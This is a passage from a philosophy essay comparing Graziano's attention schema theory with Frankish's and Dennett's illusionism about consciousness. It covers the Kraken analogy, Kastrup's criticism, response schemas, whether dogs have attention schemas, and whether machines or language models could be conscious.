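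Graziano's own work also suggests that a widespread belief can be about something that doesn't exist. In 2016 he traced belief in ghosts and gods to the machinery people use to track one another's attention, which also leads them to sense minds where there are none. He can reply that this machinery evolved to track real minds and sometimes makes mistakes. That seems right, but it means that evolution gives us reason to expect a real process somewhere in the model's history, and weaker reason to expect that everything the model depicts is real.

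### Who holds the view that Graziano rejects?

Graziano names nobody who defends hard illusionism, and says he includes it partly to mark the limits of the framework. It is easy to confuse with Frankish's strong illusionism. Frankish denies that there are any feels, but he thinks a real physical condition triggers the judgement that a feel is present, and in Graziano's terms that condition is an Item 1. Graziano recognised this in 2016, when he wrote that "something specific is present" in Frankish's version of illusionism as well as in his own. Dennett's icons likewise stand for real events in the machine.

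An illusion and a caricature still differ in how closely the model must resemble what it represents. On Frankish's comparison with the Penrose triangle, a concept of a feel can pick out a jumble of otherwise unrelated physical conditions. A caricature has to be more faithful. We can recognise a politician in a cartoon because the cartoonist exaggerates features the politician really has. Graziano's conditions for Item 1 require this kind of likeness. If neuroscientists found that reports of experience came from a dozen unrelated processes, Frankish could accept the result, but Graziano would have to give up the idea that consciousness is a caricature of attention.

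It is much harder to find a disagreement about whether feels exist. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, notes that on some views, including the one in Graziano's 2019 book, the difference between weak and strong illusionism becomes "merely verbal". Weak and strong illusionists would give the same account of the brain but could describe the feeling of seeing red differently. A weak illusionist could say that the feeling is real and is attention misdescribed, while a strong illusionist could say that there is no such feeling, only attention and a misdescription of it.

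### Attention misdescribed, or a property that nothing has?

Blackmore reports that Graziano's 2019 book compares consciousness to the Kraken, a legendary sea monster probably based on the giant squid. One could say that sailors who told stories about the Kraken were talking about giant squid and getting them wrong, or that they were talking about a monster that never existed. People who disagree about this can still agree about what lives in the sea. The answer depends on whether a word refers to whatever gave rise to its use or to whatever fits the description people attach to it.

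Jesse Prinz, another of Frankish's commentators, prefers the first approach. He argues that we learn words for feels by pointing to examples. If those examples have physical correlates, the words refer to the correlates, and feels exist. Frankish replies that a word learned this way can also acquire a description, and that continuing to use the word is misleading if the description is badly wrong. So he won't say that phenomenal consciousness is real and turns out to be a brain process.

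Frankish is still happy to say that consciousness is real. Eric Schwitzgebel had proposed defining it as the most obvious feature that uncontroversial examples of conscious states share and that unconscious states lack. Frankish accepts that there is such a feature and thinks it is a physical property that disposes us to judge that we have phenomenal properties. He can therefore affirm consciousness and deny phenomenal consciousness without using the same word for both.

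Graziano has been less consistent. In 2020 he said that i-consciousness, which he identified with attention, was the real consciousness inside us. In 2024 he said that asking which of the four items is consciousness is a mistake, like asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence". This is closer to what Blackmore wanted, since he no longer calls attention consciousness. But it also makes his own position less clear, because he still denies that consciousness is an illusion without saying as plainly what he is affirming. For a realist such as Balog, the choice of words makes little difference, since Graziano and Frankish both think that nothing has a feel in her sense.

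### "Consciousness doesn't happen"

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup pressed this complaint in *The desperate art of obfuscation* (2019), which attributes to Graziano the statement that "consciousness doesn't happen. It is a mistaken construct." The line comes from Graziano's January 2016 article in The Atlantic. A hostile blog post from the same month, Future and Cosmos' *Folly of consciousness deniers* (2016), quotes it with its opening words, "Let me be as clear as possible".

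Graziano already held the caricature view when he wrote that "consciousness doesn't happen." *Consciousness Is Not Mysterious* (Graziano, 2016), where the phrase appears, describes all the brain's internal models as "simplified caricatures" of the world. He also explains there that thoughts and memories are themselves information, so the remaining mystery is the inner feeling that seems to accompany them. In context, then, he was denying that this feeling exists as people conceive of it. But the phrase leaves readers with the impression that nothing is there, and later that year he objected to the word "illusion" for giving the same impression.

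Kastrup used the line again in an essay for IAI News, *The Mysterious Disappearance of Consciousness*, where he asked what sort of conscious inner dialogue could persuade someone that they had none. Graziano replied in *Why you don't know your own mind* that he had never denied consciousness or inner dialogue. He claimed instead that the consciousness we have differs from the one we think we have. Kastrup responded in *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness* that this contradicted the earlier line. He accused illusionists of using "consciousness" to mean felt experience when they claim to have got rid of the hard problem, and something else when critics point out that felt experience is undeniable.

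Kastrup is right about the wording, since Graziano had published almost exactly what he later denied saying. This doesn't mean the theory contradicts itself. In 2016 and afterwards, Graziano held that attention is real and that the ghostly essence people describe is not. But saying that attention is real doesn't answer a critic who asks whether the pain of a pinprick is real.

Frankish is more careful about this in his own reply to Kastrup, *The demystification of consciousness*. He affirms that we have experiences such as pain before he rejects a particular conception of what they are. He recognises that for many people this amounts to denying consciousness altogether, because they think there is no third option. He says they may be right, but that they need to argue for it.

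## Is a model of attention enough, and who has one?

*Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) started the 2020 exchange and was mostly about how theories of consciousness fit together. Graziano and his colleagues argued that neuroscientists already have the outline of an explanation but fail to recognise it because they describe its parts in different vocabularies. The journal published the article online in 2019, then with commentaries in 2020. Frankish and Dennett both wrote sympathetic commentaries, and each proposed a change.

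### A standard model

The article uses the distinction between i-consciousness (the brain's actual processing) and m-consciousness (the experience people think they have) to combine three kinds of theory. Global workspace theory explains i-consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a person who is aware of an apple must also have information about their own mental processing. In Graziano's version, this information is the attention schema, which describes the workspace and not the apple in it. Illusionism adds that the schema misdescribes the workspace as m-consciousness. Graziano notes that in some higher-order theories, a perception becomes conscious when a higher-order thought is directed at it. Theorists who hold this view would have to give it up to accept the combination, because in his theory no such change occurs and the person only has grounds for claiming an experience.

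### Frankish adds a response schema

Frankish thinks theories of consciousness tend to aim too low, by explaining only information processing, or too high, by trying to explain phenomenal consciousness as if it were real. In his 2020 commentary, *Consciousness, attention, and response*, he says Graziano is right to try to explain why people believe they have phenomenal consciousness, but he thinks the theory leaves out how experiences affect us.

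Suppose you burn your hand on a pan. An attention schema would represent your mind as having taken hold of the burn. If you were looking at an apple, it would represent your mind as having taken hold of the apple in much the same way, so it doesn't explain why you call the burn awful.

A blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *The response schema*, quotes the passage in which Frankish tries to fill this gap. When you burn yourself, nerve endings that detect damage send signals, which gain attention and enter the workspace. From there they reach the systems for memory, decisions, speech, emotion and movement, and each reacts in its own way. You want to pull away, become agitated and look for cold water. Frankish suggests that the brain builds a simplified model of this pattern of reactions, the response schema, which places it on a few scales such as approach or retreat, fight or yield, and arousal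 or depression. The brain then attaches the result to its representation of the burn. Since the model leaves out the separate reactions, the burn seems to have a single property with no parts. When you introspect, you find this property and report an awfulness you can't describe.

Graziano's account of particular feels needs something like Frankish's response schema. Graziano suggests that people claim a specific feel for a hamburger's colour and shape because their thoughts draw on both the visual model of the burger and the attention schema. In the case of the burn, their thoughts would draw on a model of damage to the hand and a model of attention to it, but neither model represents anything as bad. Frankish's proposal also addresses Dennett's hard question, since the response schema models what happens after a content reaches consciousness.

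In 2024, Frankish defended the emphasis on reactions using an example from Kammerer. A man named Piotr wakes every night in the worst pain imaginable, can't move or speak, and has forgotten everything by morning. Kammerer thinks it is intuitive that the feel alone makes Piotr's suffering bad. Frankish answers that to isolate the feel, we would have to take away far more than movement, speech and memory. Piotr would have no racing heart, no trouble thinking calmly, no desire for relief, and not even the belief that he was in pain. Frankish can't imagine a state like that being excruciating. His argument is persuasive about what makes pain bad, but it doesn't refute a realist such as Balog. She can say that the awfulness is a brain state that normally causes the reactions, which would explain why we struggle to imagine one without the other.

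The response schema is speculative, and Frankish doesn't support it with experiments like those of Webb and colleagues on attention. Its purpose is also less clear. In 2024 Frankish suggested that it helps reflective, social creatures deliberately seek out or avoid experiences. SelfAwarePatterns proposes that a brain needs it to decide which reflexes to override. An animal that never reflects on its experiences could still benefit from overriding a reflex, so which creatures we should expect to have the schema depends on which suggestion is right.

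### How closely does awareness follow attention?

Graziano calls the response schema an excellent idea and agrees that the brain must model many of its own processes. But he thinks the attention schema has a special role, like the spark plugs in an engine, because it accounts for what all experiences seem to share.

Graziano chooses attention because awareness usually rises and falls with it. When you stop attending to an object, you often stop being aware of it. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, many people counting passes in a ball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. By contrast, you can be equally aware whether you are making a decision or just looking around, and whether you are remembering last year or watching what is in front of you.

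Rosenthal and Gennaro object that people can look straight at one object and be aware of another beside it. Graziano replies that this confuses attention with the direction of gaze, since some attention has probably spread to the second object. That is a fair answer to the example, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a defender of the theory can suppose that anyone who reports being aware of something was attending to it a little.

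Experiments have produced attention without awareness. Graziano compares this to a mismatch between the arm and the arm schema. But a phantom limb is an arm schema without an arm, so by the same comparison we might expect people sometimes to have awareness without attention. Graziano and colleagues say there is no clear evidence that this happens. The lack of evidence doesn't refute the theory, because it is very hard to show that someone was paying no attention at all. Still, the simpler idea that attention is a step towards awareness fits the findings so far at least as well as the idea that awareness is a model of attention.

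Cases where awareness fails are more informative about attention. Graziano and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Tsushima and others in which people did a task while a distracting stimulus was present. The distractor drew more of their attention when they were unaware of it. If awareness were just the strongest degree of attention, we would expect the opposite. Graziano's explanation is that the brain can't restrain attention that its model doesn't represent. But as with the results of Webb and colleagues, there may be no model involved, since the system that suppresses distractors might simply fail to detect weak signals.

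Even if awareness follows attention as closely as Graziano thinks, Frankish could still be right about responses. Graziano says his theory doesn't address what makes experiences so different from one another. The attention schema could explain why people say they are having an experience, and the response schema could explain what they say it is like.

By 2024, however, Frankish was giving responses a central role in creating the sense of an inner life. Dull experiences are a problem for this stronger view. Someone looking at a blank grey wall hardly reacts to it but is as sure of having an experience as someone with toothache. Frankish can reply that even the wall changes what a person attends to and expects, and he counts such changes as responses. But if the main response the model has to represent is a change in attention, his response schema begins to look like Graziano's attention schema.

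### Dogs and the theorists' illusion

Dennett (2020), in *On track to a standard model*, calls Graziano and his colleagues "basically right" and offers what he considers friendly amendments. One concerns their statement that m-consciousness is what the brain thinks it has. Dennett objects that only people think this, and mainly reflective people. He says dogs have i-consciousness much like ours, including competition between signals for attention, but never learn to discuss with other dogs what is going on in their brains. They therefore don't develop what he calls the "theorists' illusion", and have no theory about whether there is something it is like to be a dog.

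Dennett thinks people have to learn to introspect. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, quotes a passage from the commentary in which Dennett says that nobody is born knowing how to talk about their experiences or tell them apart. We learn this partly from other people, and even adults can learn to describe experiences they once found indescribable. Dennett adds that this learning gives the brain new machinery, which also helps us control our attention.

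In 2020 Dennett attributed a kind of user illusion to dogs, clams, ticks and bacteria, but he meant only that each can detect some properties of its surroundings and not others. In 1991 he had used the phrase for people's simplified access to their own minds. A tick could have a user illusion in the 2020 sense without having any model of itself.

Graziano firmly disagrees. Many animals can direct their attention instead of just having it drawn to whatever moves or shines. He thinks this requires a control model, and guesses that most mammals and birds have an attention schema that works much like ours. On his theory, these animals "know" that they have subjective experience in the same way they "know" about their bodies, though they may be unable to reflect on it.

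This conclusion is too strong, because a model can improve control without being necessary for it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without a model of the room, so a bird's good control of its attention is evidence that it has an attention schema but doesn't prove it.

Graziano suspects that he and Dennett are talking about different levels of model. He agrees that only humans have myths about ghosts and theories about the soul, but thinks these grow out of a simpler model that we share with many animals. This removes part of the disagreement. Graziano takes Dennett to be saying that dogs don't need an attention schema, but Dennett's remarks about comparing notes show only that dogs lack the theorists' illusion, and a dog could lack that illusion and still have the schema.

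Graziano and Dennett still seem to disagree about where the mysterious essence comes from. Graziano thinks it is already there in the automatic model, while Dennett thinks people acquire it by talking and theorising. Graziano and colleagues describe a relevant experiment in which participants saw a face gazing at an object and judged how the object might tip over. Their judgements were consistent with a gentle force from the face pushing on the object. The effect disappeared when the face wore a blindfold, or when participants were told that the face was attending to something farther away. When asked directly, participants showed no awareness of treating the gaze this way.

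This favours Graziano, because the participants seem to have had a false model of attention that they hadn't reached by reasoning. But people grow up with phrases like "a piercing look" and stories about the evil eye, so they might still have learned the model. The experiment also concerned other people's attention, so Graziano must also assume that we model our own in a similar way.

Research on animals and children could help separate the two views. Researchers could train monkeys to signal whether they had seen a faint flash, and then test whether unseen flashes disrupt their attention more than seen ones. If unseen flashes do disrupt it more, the link between awareness and control probably doesn't depend on conversation. If Dennett is right that social learning installs the machinery, children should get better at some kinds of attention as they learn to talk about their experiences,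 beyond the improvement that comes with age. Neither result would show whether a monkey represents its attention as an intangible essence, which is what would make its model an illusion.

For Frankish, much less depends on the answer, because he thinks conscious experiences consist of the reactions themselves, not the brain's monitoring of them. A dog without a response schema or theory of consciousness could therefore be in severe pain. Being unable to reflect might spare the dog some worry, but would also deprive it of some sources of comfort.

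### Machines

None of the three thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue as such. Graziano suspects that computers helped make the hard problem seem important. When William James wrote about the "stream of consciousness" in 1890, he meant thoughts, memories and impressions. Graziano suggests that as computers took over more of these abilities, people felt threatened and looked for something in the mind that couldn't be computed. This is guesswork about motives, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who made the phrase "what it is like" famous in 1974, used bats as his main example, not computers.

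Graziano and colleagues outline a version of Graziano's talking robot built from three neural networks, one that pays attention, one that models this attention and one that speaks. They say this machine would have no experiences but would think and claim that it had m-consciousness. In *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, Graziano and Webb describe a project, based on the same theory, to build a machine "that has subjective awareness". These descriptions conflict only if people have something the machine would lack, and Graziano denies that they do.

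A machine's claim to be conscious would be weak evidence that it had an attention schema. Graziano's principle implies that the information behind the claim must be somewhere in the machine, but a language model could have learned it from human writing. Its claim might then correspond to nothing in the machine, as hard illusionists would say of our own claims. Researchers would have to look inside the machine for a model that tracks its attention and helps to control it.

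Dennett's view of dogs suggests that a machine's upbringing would matter too. In the 1990s he worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a humanoid robot with eyes, arms and touch sensors. They planned to give Cog a long infancy in which it would learn to coordinate its hands and eyes and pick up some everyday psychology. Dennett's most distant hope was that it would eventually talk about its own subjectivity. A robot that learned to do this by talking with people and comparing its reports with theirs could acquire the theorists' illusion the way we do.

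Frankish proposes that researchers study how a creature responds to a standard range of stimuli and use the results to place it in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions. They could then ask what kind of concern it deserves, given what it is sensitive to and how it reacts. He prefers this approach to asking whether a machine is conscious. He mentions AIs, insects and aliens as beings whose consciousness we currently have little idea how to judge.

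The proposal is easier to apply to animals than to machines. We can recognise a dog's aversion to pain because it resembles ours and evolved for similar reasons. A program can say it is in distress without having anything like the bodily and mental reactions that Frankish identifies with pain. Researchers would first have to decide which of its internal changes count as reactions, and what would make any of them bad for the program. Frankish accepts that science can't settle how much weight to give another creature's suffering, but with machines it is also hard to say what we should measure in the first place.
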